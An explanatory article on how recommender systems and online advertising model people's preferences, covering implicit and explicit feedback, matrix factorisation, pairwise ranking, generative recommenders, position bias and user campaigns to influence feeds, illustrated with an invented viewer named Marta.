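# How recommender systems and online advertising model people's preferences

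## What does it mean to model someone's preferences?

A recommender system is software that takes a collection too large for anyone to look through and picks the few items that a particular person will see. Recommenders fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, the feeds of social networks and the "you may also like" rows of online shops. Online advertising uses closely related software to pick adverts. Both kinds of software base their choices on predictions of what a particular person will click, watch or buy if the page offers it to her.

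These predictions influence a large share of what people watch. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) estimated that Netflix's recommender influenced about 80% of the hours its members streamed, with search accounting for the rest. Recommendations also drive more viewing on YouTube than subscriptions or search do, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a post by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube.

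### A score for every option

A preference model scores each option by how much a given person will probably like it, or how likely they are to choose it. *Learning Complex Users' Preferences for Recommender Systems* (2021) represents these scores as a matrix R, with a row for every user and a column for every item. The entry R_ij is user i's preference for item j. Almost all the entries are missing because no user has tried more than a small fraction of the items, so the model estimates them from the few that exist.

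Marta, an invented user, opens a video site at midnight, and the site has to rank four videos for her. Over the past month it has shown her twenty videos of each kind and recorded which ones she clicked and how long she stayed.

| Video on offer | Clicks in 20 showings | Minutes watched per click | Score: expected minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity interview clip | 12 | 5 | 3.0 |
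| Portuguese lesson | 2 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Football highlights | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Bread-baking tutorial | 1 | 8 | 0.4 |

The first column lists the options, and the next two show Marta's recorded behaviour. The score is the share of showings she clicked multiplied by the minutes she then watched, so the celebrity clip gets 12/20 × 5 = 3.0. The options appear on her screen sorted by score.

Suppose the site instead ranked items by click probability, the predicted chance that a person clicks an item if the site shows it. Football (0.30) would then move ahead of the Portuguese lesson (0.10). The order would change because the company chose a different thing to predict, even though Marta's record stayed the same.

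A real system would use more than twenty showings. It also draws on the records of people whose histories resemble Marta's, which lets it score kinds of video she has never encountered. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan who gets jazz recommendations because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz.

The definition of a preference model covers both liking and choosing, but Marta's scores measure only choosing. The table doesn't show whether she likes the celebrity clips or is glad afterwards that she watched them.

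### What Marta does and what she says

Recommenders learn from two kinds of data. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as a click, a purchase or the minutes someone spends on a video. Explicit feedback is what a person deliberately tells the system, through a rating, a survey answer or a "not interested" button. Marta's table contains only implicit feedback.

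Implicit feedback is plentiful because people produce it just by using the site, but it is easy to misread. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that a click can be accidental and a purchase can be a gift. A missing click is even harder to interpret. If Marta has never clicked a chess video, she may dislike chess, or the site may never have shown her one. Unlike a rating scale, which lets people register dislike, a record of clicks mostly contains things people chose.

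Explicit feedback has a different weakness. Earlier research cited in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) found that only a small percentage of users give it, and that the resulting data skew towards more expressive users.

The line between explicit and implicit feedback is also blurrier than the definitions suggest. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu, and found people swiping quickly past a post to get fewer like it, or clicking on something to get more. They call this "intentional implicit feedback". Likes are also classified inconsistently. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection* counts a like as explicit feedback, while Li and colleagues mention liking as an example of implicit feedback. Platforms tend to avoid the distinction by speaking of engagement, which covers all the measured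 actions a person takes on content, such as watching, liking, commenting and sharing.

Now suppose the site asks Marta what she would like more of, and she answers "language lessons". She has been meaning to learn Portuguese for a year. Economists would call her taste for celebrity clips a revealed preference, one that an observer infers from her choices. Her survey answer is a stated preference, one she reports when asked.

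The site might also care about Marta's considered interests, meaning what she would endorse on reflection, when informed and free of momentary impulses. These can differ from her survey answer. She may have said "language lessons" because it sounded respectable, but after thinking it over, she might settle on three lessons a week and a few clips before bed, with no guilt about the clips. Her clicks and survey answers are imperfect evidence of that conclusion, which no log or questionnaire records.

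People who build these systems have drawn opposite lessons from this gap. Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice-president of product, described viewers who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to an Adam Sandler comedy, yet watch the comedy ten times as often. "What you do versus what you say you like are different things," Yellin said (Tubefilter, 2017), and Netflix gave more weight to what viewers did. Goodrow, by contrast, admitted to sometimes staying up late watching random videos on YouTube instead of learning a language there, and wrote that YouTube did not want viewers to regret what they watched.

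Yellin's example is weaker evidence than it looks. A five-star rating records how good someone thinks the documentary is, and pressing play records what they feel like watching that night, so they can admire one film and choose another without being inconsistent. Marta's case is harder, because her wish to learn Portuguese and her midnight viewing compete for the same half hour. Theories of why people choose against their own plans are relevant to her case, but the conflict between the two records is clear without them.

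### From billions of videos to ten

YouTube chose Marta's four videos from the billions it holds. Running a detailed model on all of them each time somebody opens the site would take far too long, so large systems split the work into two stages, retrieval and ranking. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) already described this split as "classic".

Retrieval, or candidate generation, is a fast and rough search. On YouTube it narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, part of a course for engineers. A second model then scores those candidates and selects the ten or so that the person will see. Google's *Scoring*, from the same course, explains why the first stage doesn't also do the ranking. A system may run several candidate generators, such as one for items related to past viewing and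 another for popular items, and their scores may not be comparable. With fewer candidates to score, the system can also use a more complex model that takes in more about the person and the situation. After scoring, the system removes items the user has explicitly disliked and can favour fresh or varied ones.

The social network X publishes code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can see in some detail how it works. According to X (2026), the system retrieves recent posts from accounts the user follows and also searches posts from all other accounts. For that search, one neural network turns the user's characteristics and history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another network does the same for every post. The system multiplies the user's embedding by each post's, entry by entry, and adds up the results (a dot product), then keeps the posts with the highest totals.

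The ranking model takes the user's history and the surviving posts and predicts the probability of fifteen separate actions. Some are welcome, such as liking, replying and sharing. Others are signs of annoyance, such as muting the author or reporting the post. A ranking formula, which is a weighted sum, then turns the fifteen predictions into one score:

score = Σ weight_i × P(action_i)

X's ranking system gives positive weights to likes and shares and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The weights determine how many likes count as much as one reply, but PPC Land (2026) reported that X left them out when it released the code in January 2026. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, and a later step lowers the scores of posts from authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly.

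The split matters for somebody like Marta because ranking can only reorder the videos that retrieval selects. If retrieval searches for videos similar to those in her history, and her history is mostly celebrity clips, few Portuguese lessons may reach the ranking stage, even if they would have scored well there.

An advertising system adds a third party, the advertiser, who pays to reach the person. The platform chooses which advert to show through an auction, which typically combines what advertisers will pay with the platform's predictions of a click or conversion (the action an advertiser is paying for, such as a purchase or sign-up).

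### From stars to watch time

The earliest recommenders asked people what they liked. Elaine Rich's Grundy, from 1979, asked readers questions, used their answers to sort them into stereotypes, and suggested books to match.

*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) used ratings from other readers instead of stereotypes. It was designed for Usenet, a network of discussion boards with more than 8,000 groups and far more articles than anyone could read. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5. For each reader, servers found others whose past scores agreed with that reader's, and used their scores for a new article to predict how much the reader would like it. The paper's premise was that "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again". This method is called collaborative filtering and remains a basic technique of the field.

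GroupLens let readers endorse an article with a click or a keystroke or two. In an earlier version, they had to pull down a menu and wait for a window first, and a pilot test persuaded the researchers that even a few seconds of extra effort mattered. The GroupLens reading programs also timed how long people spent on each article, but the servers did not yet use those times in their predictions.

Ratings were at their most prominent during the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for an algorithm that predicted members' star ratings 10% better than Netflix's own. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in September 2009. According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, the training data contained 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 users. That is an average of more than 200 ratings per user, but it covers just under 1.2% of the possible user-film pairs.

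By then Netflix was moving from DVDs to streaming. When it posted DVDs, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched the disc at all. Streaming let the company record what each member played, when and on which device, and which recommendations the member had passed over. In a 2012 post excerpted in KDnuggets' *Netflix Recommendations* (2012), Netflix engineers warned that ranking by predicted rating alone could leave out titles a member would want to watch but might not rate highly. In 2017 Netflix replaced the stars with thumbs up and down. Tests of the change had increased ratings activity by 200%, according to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, so the reluctance to rate depended partly on the design of the button. But the "% Match" figure that replaced the stars beside each title was based on the member's viewing habits and behaviour.

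YouTube made the same choice. It had thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and survey responses, but Covington and colleagues trained their retrieval model on watches, counting a completed video as a positive example. They used watches because these outnumbered explicit responses by orders of magnitude, and explicit responses were extremely sparse for obscure videos.

Designers also had to decide which behaviour to count, and YouTube changed its decision. Goodrow's post describes a viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on one promising title after another and finds only fans talking about the match. A system that counted clicks would record each one as a success. YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it considered time spent a better guide to value, and it later added surveys when time spent proved to have problems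 too.

### Accurate predictions, wrong target

Watch time fixed the Wimbledon problem because a click there was a poor predictor of what the viewer would do next. Marta's problem is different because the site correctly predicts that she will click the celebrity clip and watch about five minutes of it.

The usual tests of a recommender cannot detect this problem. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a test that Netflix ran on historical data. Netflix trained a model on records that ended two days earlier, had it rank the catalogue, and checked how high it had placed the videos that members went on to play. A model that ranks celebrity clips first for Marta passes this test every night, and a better predictor would rank them first with more confidence.

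Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that maximising Netflix's revenue comes close to maximising the value members get, because that revenue came entirely from subscriptions that members could easily cancel. Netflix tested new algorithms in live experiments that measured whether members stayed, as well as how much they watched. Asking people what they want isn't a sure guide either. The paper reports that customers ask for as much choice as possible but do better with a few compelling options.

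This is a serious argument, and keeping a subscription is surely more deliberate than clicking at midnight. But it is also a blunt measure. By the paper's calculation, when about half of the members in a test stay, detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point takes roughly two million members in each group. Netflix therefore relied on viewing time, which correlates strongly with staying. Marta could watch for hours, keep paying, and still wish at the end of the year that she had learned some Portuguese. Or she could be content with her clips, and her survey answer could have been the mistake. The site's record of her behaviour would look the same in both cases.

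## How does a recommender learn preferences from past behaviour?

Marta's scores came from simple counting, but counting can't score videos she has never come across, which are nearly all the videos on the site. To score those, a recommender has to use what other people did.

### A few numbers for each person and each video

The classic method is matrix factorisation. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector, and predicts a user's preference for an item from the dot product of their vectors. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) describe the method in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. Their winning entries in the Netflix Prize combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from versions of this method.

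Suppose each vector has just two numbers. Marta's is (1.0, 0.5). The celebrity clip, item A, has (0.8, 0.2), and the Portuguese lesson, item B, has (0.1, 0.9). Then:

score of A = 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90

score of B = 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

No one decides in advance that the first number measures a taste for light entertainment or the second a taste for learning things. The training procedure finds whatever dimensions fit the data, typically 20 to 100, and engineers can check afterwards whether they make sense. In the Netflix data, the first dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads, and the second from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Other dimensions may have no interpretation.

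Training starts from arbitrary numbers and corrects them one known rating at a time. Say Marta's true rating of the clip, on this scale, is 1.0. The prediction of 0.90 is 0.10 too low, so the procedure moves each vector slightly towards the other. With a step size of 0.1, the clip's vector becomes (0.81, 0.205), Marta's becomes (1.008, 0.502), and the prediction rises to 0.92. Marta's new vector also changes her predicted scores for every other video. The clip's new vector changes its predicted scores for everybody else, so one person's behaviour affects predictions about another's.

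Over the whole dataset, the procedure looks for the vectors that minimise

Σ (r_ui − q_i · p_u)² + λ(‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖²)

Here r_ui is user u's rating of item i, p_u and q_i are their vectors, and the sum runs over the known ratings. The second term penalises large numbers in the vectors, which stops the model from fitting every quirk of the data. With 100 numbers for each user and film, the model compresses the Netflix Prize's 100 million ratings into about 50 million numbers, which it then uses to predict the other 8.4 billion cells of the matrix.

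Part of a rating has nothing to do with personal taste. Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe, a harsh critic who rates films 0.3 stars below average, and *Titanic*, which gets 0.5 stars more than the average film. If the overall average is 3.7, the model predicts 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars before accounting for Joe's tastes. The dot product only has to account for the difference between this baseline and Joe's actual rating.

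### Viewing as evidence

That formula doesn't work when the data are clicks or viewings. These don't include dislikes, so a model could fit the data perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything. Training therefore has to include the things people didn't watch, even though not watching something is an ambiguous signal.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, dealt with this by splitting each observation in two. The preference is 1 if the person watched any of the show and 0 if not. The confidence measures how much weight to put on that 1 or 0:

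confidence = 1 + α × (number of times watched)

They found that α = 40 worked well. A show Marta has watched twice then gets a confidence of 81, and a show she has never watched gets 1, so an error of the same size counts 81 times as much for the first show. The zero for the unwatched show is still used, but only as weak evidence. Separating preference from confidence also avoids treating hours watched as a measure of how much someone likes a show. Someone may watch their favourite film only once but watch a series they quite like every week.

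Hu and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 television set-top boxes, using four weeks of viewing to predict the fifth. They left out shows that a household had already watched, since those are easy to predict. For this test they used a logarithmic version of the confidence formula, because some recorders had logged hundreds of viewings of one programme. They also gave less weight to shows that came on after the viewer had stopped changing channels and perhaps fallen asleep. The third show in a row counted for half, and the fifth for about 1%.

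The test measured how far down the ranked list, on average, the shows that people went on to watch appeared. A random list would put them 50% of the way down, and a list sorted by popularity put them at 16.5%. Matrix factorisation lowered the figure to 13.4% using the raw amounts of viewing, 10.5% using plain ones and zeros, and 8.6% once the confidence levels were added. Most of the improvement over popularity therefore came from changing how the model interpreted viewing as evidence of preference.

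Surprisingly, more viewing did not make a household noticeably easier to predict, except among households with almost no history. Hu and colleagues suspected that the heaviest viewers were often several people sharing a television. Because a preference model describes an account, it may combine the preferences of several people.

### Learning from pairs

To sort a page, a system only needs to get the scores in the right order. In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) used this fact to design a training method called Bayesian Personalised Ranking. They objected to the usual practice of training a model to output 1 for viewed items and 0 for the rest, because the rest includes everything the system might recommend next. A model that fit such data exactly would give all of those items a zero and could not rank them.

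Their method trains on pairs instead. If Marta watched the celebrity clip and not the Portuguese lesson, it assumes that she prefers the clip. It assumes nothing about two videos she has watched, or two she hasn't. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

P(Marta prefers A to B) = σ(0.90 − 0.55) = σ(0.35) ≈ 0.59

Training draws pairs at random and adjusts the numbers to raise this probability. The adjustment is proportional to the gap between the probability and 1, which is 0.41 here, so a pair whose probability is already close to 1 barely changes the numbers.

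The method's weak point is its assumption that Marta prefers a lesson she watched to one she didn't, since the site may never have shown her the unwatched one. This bias in the data affects every method that learns from logs.

### The same formula in language models

The BPR formula has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, which is much older than recommenders. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor i in a contest has a strength u_i, and

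P(i beats j) = e^(u_i) / (e^(u_i) + e^(u_j)) = σ(u_i − u_j)

This is the calculation that gave 0.59, with Marta's scores in place of the strengths. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

Developers of language models use the same formula to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. A person chooses between two answers to the same prompt. A language model with an extra output layer gives each answer a score r, and training reduces −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). BPR minimises the same quantity, plus a penalty on large numbers.

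| | Bayesian Personalised Ranking | Reward model for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares | Nobody directly; the method infers a comparison from what a user did and didn't watch | A person who sees both answers and picks one |
| Objects of the comparison | Two items, for one particular user | Two answers to one prompt |
| Use of the score | Sorting items for that user | A training signal that changes how the language model answers |

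The standard reward model also learns one scoring function from everybody's choices, whereas BPR learns a separate order for each user.

Both give every option a single score, so neither can represent preferences that go round in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. Marta might pick the celebrity clip over football and football over the lesson, yet pick the lesson over the clip because seeing those two side by side reminds her of her plan. No three scores can reproduce that pattern. Fang and colleagues point out that a full table of pairwise probabilities for n objects has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, and Bradley–Terry has to produce them all from n − 1 free parameters.

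### Vectors that change as Marta watches

Basic matrix factorisation stores a fixed vector for every user and item. A two-tower model computes the vectors instead, with one neural network (a tower) for users and another for items. X uses a two-tower model to find posts from unfamiliar accounts.

The design suits retrieval because the item network can run in advance. When Marta opens the site, only the user network has to run, and a fast search then finds the item vectors with the highest dot products. Because the two networks work separately, however, the user network has to summarise Marta in one vector without taking any particular video into account. This limitation is one reason for using a more detailed ranking model afterwards.

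Basic matrix factorisation ignores the order of a person's history, so a film watched last year counts as much as one watched last night. A sequential recommender processes the history in order, and most now use a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) describes the usual design. Each item in the history becomes a vector, with a second vector added to mark its position. The transformer's layers combine information across positions, and the output at the last position becomes the user's vector. Each item's score is the dot product of its vector and the user's, as in matrix factorisation. But Marta's vector is now recalculated from her history, so a week of Portuguese lessons could change it a lot.

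Longer histories seem to help. In *TransAct V2* (2025), Pinterest's engineers tested this on past data, training on 6.9 billion examples from 182 million users. A model that used recent actions beat the baseline by 8.9% at placing the pins people saved among its top three. Adding each user's lifelong history raised the improvement to 13.3%, and fewer of the pins that people hid appeared in the model's top three.

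### Writing out the next video

Generative recommenders generate the next item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence, instead of choosing from a list of candidates. A vocabulary with a separate word for each of several billion videos would be unmanageable, so engineers first give every video a short code, called a semantic ID.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with 400 million daily users, makes these codes. A model condenses each video's caption, speech, on-screen text and frames into vectors, and is trained to give similar vectors to videos that appeal to the same people. A clustering algorithm sorts the videos into, say, 8,192 groups, and the group's number becomes the first part of the video's code. The system subtracts the group's centre from the video's vectors, clusters the remainders to get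 the second part, and repeats this step for the third. Two interviews with the same celebrity might be coded 412–77–3051 and 412–77–1188. Three parts allow about 550 billion codes, far more than there are videos.

The recommender uses the user's history to predict the first part of a code, then the second given the first, then the third. It keeps many promising partial codes at each step, so it finishes with hundreds of candidates.

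YouTube's version starts from Gemini, Google's language model. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) first trained it on an equal mix of viewing histories and video descriptions, to connect the codes with words. They then trained it to predict the videos that people clicked. To test what Gemini and the extra YouTube training each contributed, they measured how often the next video was among the model's ten best guesses. With neither, the figure was 19%. Starting from Gemini raised it to 23%, the YouTube training alone raised it to 27%, and the two together raised it to 28%. General knowledge of language therefore helps, but data about YouTube can replace most of that benefit.

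In *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), Netflix instead writes out a member's history as text, feeds it to a language model, and scores the entire catalogue in one pass without generating anything. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a revised version of Kuaishou's design that needs 94% less computation, and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds separate output modules for watch time, sharing and new videos.

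All of these systems have gone through live tests, in which a random share of users gets the new system.

| System | Compared with | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou | The older multi-stage system | 5% of traffic, one week | Time in app +0.54%; +1.24% in the Lite app |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, Kuaishou | The first OneRec | 5% of traffic, one week | Time in app +0.47%; +0.74% in the Lite app |
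| He and colleagues, YouTube | The best existing retrieval model, with an equally enlarged quota | Size and length not stated | Views +0.80% for long videos, +0.39% for Shorts |
| Li and colleagues, Netflix | The existing ranking model | About 10% of traffic, four weeks | Core metric +0.006% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, Kwai (Brazil) | OneRec with a single output module | 7.3% of devices, seven days | Time per device +0.37% |

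These numbers are small, but the older systems had been tuned for years, and Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as statistically significant. The case for the new designs rests at least as much on efficiency. Kuaishou puts OneRec's operating expenses at 10.6% of the old pipeline's, and Netflix's model needed about a fortieth of the labelled examples in its final stage of training.

The first OneRec test also casts some doubt on how much generating the recommendations contributed. On its own, the generative model matched the old system on time in the app (+0.01%) but got 2% fewer likes and almost 3% fewer follows. The 0.54% gain appeared only when a separate reward model picked the best of the generated videos, so defining a good recommendation better mattered more in that test than the new way of producing one.

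### Newcomers

Everything so far depends on a history, and new users and new items have none. Koren and colleagues call this the cold start problem.

For a new user, popularity is a reasonable first guess. In the television test, ranking shows by popularity put the ones people went on to watch about a sixth of the way down the list, without using any information about the household. A system can also use registration details. Koren and colleagues give each attribute, such as an age group or postcode, its own vector and add these to the user's vector. If the television data are a guide, the system can rely on the user's own behaviour quite soon, since only households with almost no history got clearly worse predictions.

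A new video has no viewers to learn from, so the system has to use the video's content. A two-tower model can compute a vector from the title and topic on the day of upload. Item codes are also based on content. If a new interview gets a code beginning with 412–77, the model can immediately apply what it has learned about that prefix.

Two live tests at Kuaishou suggest that good codes help most when there is little past behaviour to learn from. *Stop Treating Collisions Equally* (2026) tested improved codes in the company's shopping service for five days, on more than 20 million users. When a generative model retrieved the videos, completed orders rose by 0.21% overall but by 6.42% for videos with fewer than 100 views in their first two days. *DAS* (2025) reports that a test on Kuaishou's advertising platform, covering about 40 million users, raised revenue by 3.48% overall and by 8.98%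 in cold-start cases.

However, codes don't guarantee new videos an audience. When Kuaishou sent every request from a separate 1% test group to OneRec-V2, likes, follows, comments and shares rose by 9.6% to 29.2%, but views of cold-start videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite app. A likely reason is that a model trained on what people have already enjoyed has little basis for recommending a video that nobody has seen.

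*Multi-Decoder OneRec* reserves a fixed quota of places among the candidates for new videos, rather than relying on better predictions. One of its output modules handles only these videos. In the Brazilian test, the cold-start measure rose by 2.09% and total time still went up. Such a quota uses some of people's attention to find out what they think of new things.

### What the training rewards

Each of these models is trained to meet a target narrower than the word "preference" suggests, so a model could predict Marta's midnight clicks perfectly without capturing what she prefers more broadly. Koren and colleagues' model is trained to reproduce star ratings, and Hu and colleagues' to reproduce what a television played. BPR is trained to rank watched items above unwatched ones. He and colleagues' model is trained to produce the code of the video a person clicked, and a handcrafted reward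 determines which clicks are used for training.

People can only click on what they see, so a model trained on their clicks learns partly from what the previous recommender showed them. The *OneRec Technical Report* gives this as the reason for a second stage of training, in which the model generates its own candidates and a reward model scores them. But the reward model was also trained on clicks, likes and viewing.

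Companies also try to train recommenders towards good long-term outcomes, such as members returning to the service. Li and colleagues at Netflix weight each training example by how strongly that kind of viewing has been associated with such outcomes. They warn that without these weights, the model might favour binge-watching over discovery. Yet *GenPage* (2026), another Netflix paper from the same summer, uses a series binged in one night as its example of strong satisfaction, and gives it more reward than a film watched for ten minutes. Both papers can be right, because people regret only some of their binges.

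Kuaishou uses the term "viral content farms" for accounts that mostly post recycled clips of uneven quality. Without a filter, its recommender, OneRec, showed more of these clips than the company wanted, because the reward used to train it didn't reflect that preference. Engineers then reduced the reward for such videos once they passed a set share of recommendations. Their exposure fell by 9.59%, and watch time held steady.

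The problem comes from the data. The BPR formula would work just as well on choices Marta made on a Sunday afternoon, while looking at her plans for the year, as on choices inferred from her midnight viewing. Training on the Sunday choices would raise the Portuguese lesson's score instead of the clip's. Such choices are much harder to collect, though some platforms now train on survey answers.

In 2008, Hu and colleagues pointed out that the standard test measures how well a model predicts future behaviour, whereas a recommender is supposed to lead people to things they would not otherwise have found. They could not see how to measure whether it does so without studying and surveying users in depth.

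## Which actions count as signs of preference, and how much does each count?

Besides clicks and viewing, a platform records whether Marta liked a video, commented on it, sent it to a friend, scrolled past it or pressed "not interested". Some of these actions happen thousands of times more often than others, and all of them have causes besides liking or disliking the video.

| Action | How common | What besides liking or disliking can cause it |
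|---|---|---|
| Skip | The usual response to most items in a feed | Bad timing; having seen the item already; a headline that told the whole story |
| Watch time | Available for every video that plays | Autoplay; a viewer who has left the room; a slow video |
| Click | Fairly common | A misleading title; curiosity; a slip of the thumb |
| Like | Much rarer than a view | Politeness to a friend; agreement with the headline |
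| Comment | Usually rarer than a like | Anger; a wish to correct a mistake; a question from the author |
| Share | Usually rarer than a like | Mockery; a warning; usefulness to somebody else |
| Purchase | Rare | A gift; a discount; a need that has now gone away |
| Hide or "not interested" | Very rare | Too much of a good thing; fear of spoilers |

Actions that take effort are usually better evidence that the person cared, but there are fewer of them to learn from. They also don't always show that the person was pleased, since writing an angry comment takes more effort than pressing "like".

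Skips are especially hard to interpret. In an experiment in *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), people chose posts from a Reddit page and then explained why they had passed over one of the others. Among the 84 who wrote in their own reason, 24 were tired of politics, 11 had got everything they needed without clicking, and 8 had seen the post before. A recommender that treated all of these skips as dislike would be wrong about the last two groups, and those who got what they needed without clicking may even have enjoyed the post.

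Likes are less deliberate than they appear. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people voted on 73% of posts without reading the content. They also cite a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations. Someone who doesn't know what the button does has little reason to press it, so the company can infer very little from the fact that a person hasn't pressed it.

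### Correcting for position

Where an item appears on the page also affects what people do with it. Suppose a site shows a football clip in the top slot, which people look at on 90% of visits, and a cooking clip in a lower slot, which they look at on only 30%. People click the football clip on 9% of visits and the cooking clip on 6%. But when they look at the clips, they click the cooking clip 20% of the time and the football clip only 10%.

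The standard correction assumes that a click requires two things, noticing the item and finding it appealing:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(click if examined)

Dividing the click rate by the examination rate gives the appeal of each clip:

football: 9% / 90% = 10%

cooking: 6% / 30% = 20%

The cooking clip is twice as appealing once people notice it, but its position affects how many people do. This is position bias, and a model that doesn't correct for it will learn to rank highly whatever the previous model put at the top.

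Engineers can build the same correction into training by weighting each click by 1 divided by the chance that the person examined the slot. This method is called inverse propensity weighting. A click in the top slot counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 clicks, and one in the lower slot as 1/0.3 = 3.33. In 1,000 showings each, the football clip's 90 clicks become 100 and the cooking clip's 60 become 200. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2017) developed this approach for search results in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*.

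The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Examination depends on the slot alone. A bright thumbnail that catches the eye from the bottom of the page breaks this assumption, and the formula then overstates the item's appeal.
- Once someone has noticed an item, its position doesn't affect whether they click. This fails if people trust whatever the site ranks first.
- Neighbouring items make no difference. A decent clip may look better beside three dull ones.
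- The examination rates are right. If people really examined the lower slot on 60% of visits, the cooking clip's appeal would be 10%, the same as football's.

The rates are hard to observe directly, but a site can estimate them by moving the same items between slots at random. Any difference in clicks must then come from the slots.

In a 2025 experiment, Chan and colleagues showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's "popular" page, each with ten posts, and gave them two minutes to pick one to three they wanted to read more about. Everyone did this for three sets of posts. The researchers rotated the posts through the ten positions so that different people saw the same post at different ranks.

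Placing a post in the lower half of the page cut its odds of selection by about 40% compared with the top, but only 27 participants (4.6%) named position as a reason for their choice. Moving a post from the lower half to the top raised its odds by about 70% (1/0.6 ≈ 1.7), a larger effect than the roughly 40% increase when a post was on a topic the participant had declared an interest in.

The raw counts can also give a rough estimate of relative examination rates. Participants picked the post in the top slot 628 times and the post in the ninth slot 386 times. Because the posts rotated, the two slots held much the same material, so by the formula the ninth slot's examination rate would be about 61% of the top slot's.

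The experiment also offers some support for the second assumption. Participants rated posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and rank had no significant effect on these ratings. On Reddit's popular page, a high position seems to have brought posts more attention without making them look better. In research on search engines, however, people judged higher results more credible, so whether the assumption holds may depend on the kind of page.

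However, participants saw screenshots and had to choose something from every set. In a real feed, many people stop scrolling before the tenth post, which probably makes the effect of position larger.

### Items that nobody saw

Position bias is a mild case of selection bias, the problem that a log covers only what the previous recommender showed. For example, Marta's log has plenty of evidence about celebrity clips but hardly any about chess.

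Inverse propensity weighting can help here as well, using the chance that the system showed an item instead of the chance that someone examined a slot. But small chances produce huge weights. If the site shows chess to people like Marta once in a thousand visits, one accidental click counts as a thousand clicks. If it never shows her chess, the formula would have to divide by zero.

A site can only fix a zero by showing the item to somebody. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code that X published in August 2026, describes a rule for doing this. The system can lift one post to around fifteenth place in a reader's feed if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Chan and colleagues suggest occasionally shuffling the top few posts, which would give a site cleaner evidence about all of them. With either method, some readers see a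 post that the model predicted they would like less.

### People who train their feeds

Many people think about the recommender when they click, but the corrections so far have assumed that they don't. The Chinese app users in the first section swiped quickly past posts to get fewer like them, and Marta could play Portuguese lessons on mute while she cooks to get more of them. Her log would then be a better record of what she wants to be offered than of what she enjoys watching.

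People sometimes click on things to influence what appears in other people's feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, for this reason. Some do so in organised campaigns. For example, readers on TikTok have promoted books by authors from marginalised groups because they believe the recommender suppresses them.

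Fedorova and colleagues used game theory to study when such a campaign would work. Their recommender fills in a matrix of users and items, as in matrix factorisation, but has explored only enough to learn the strong patterns. When a minority's tastes have little in common with the majority's, they form a weak pattern, so the recommender misses them and shows the minority the majority's favourites.

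An invented example with ten readers and two books shows how a campaign can change this. Eight readers give a bestseller 1 and a niche novel 0, and the other two do the reverse. The strength of a pattern (its singular value) is here the square root of the number of readers who share it, so 2.83 for the bestseller and 1.41 for the novel. If the recommender cannot detect patterns weaker than 1.7, it gets no information about the two niche readers and recommends the bestseller to them by default.

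Now three of the bestseller's readers also give the novel 0.95. The weaker pattern rises to 1.75, so the recommender detects it and offers the novel to the niche readers. The three who helped still get the bestseller because they rated it slightly higher. Had they given the novel 1.1, the recommender would have misclassified them as niche readers and offered them the novel as well. Fedorova and colleagues prove that such campaigns can improve some people's recommendations without making anybody's worse, provided that the boost is large enough for the recommender to detect the weaker pattern and small enough to avoid this misclassification.

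The platform can gain too, whether it aims for accuracy or engagement, even though the campaigners see themselves as protesting against it. Its recommendations improve, and total ratings in the example rise from 10 to 12.85. The extra 2.85 came from readers who wanted to help an author and may have had no interest in the book.

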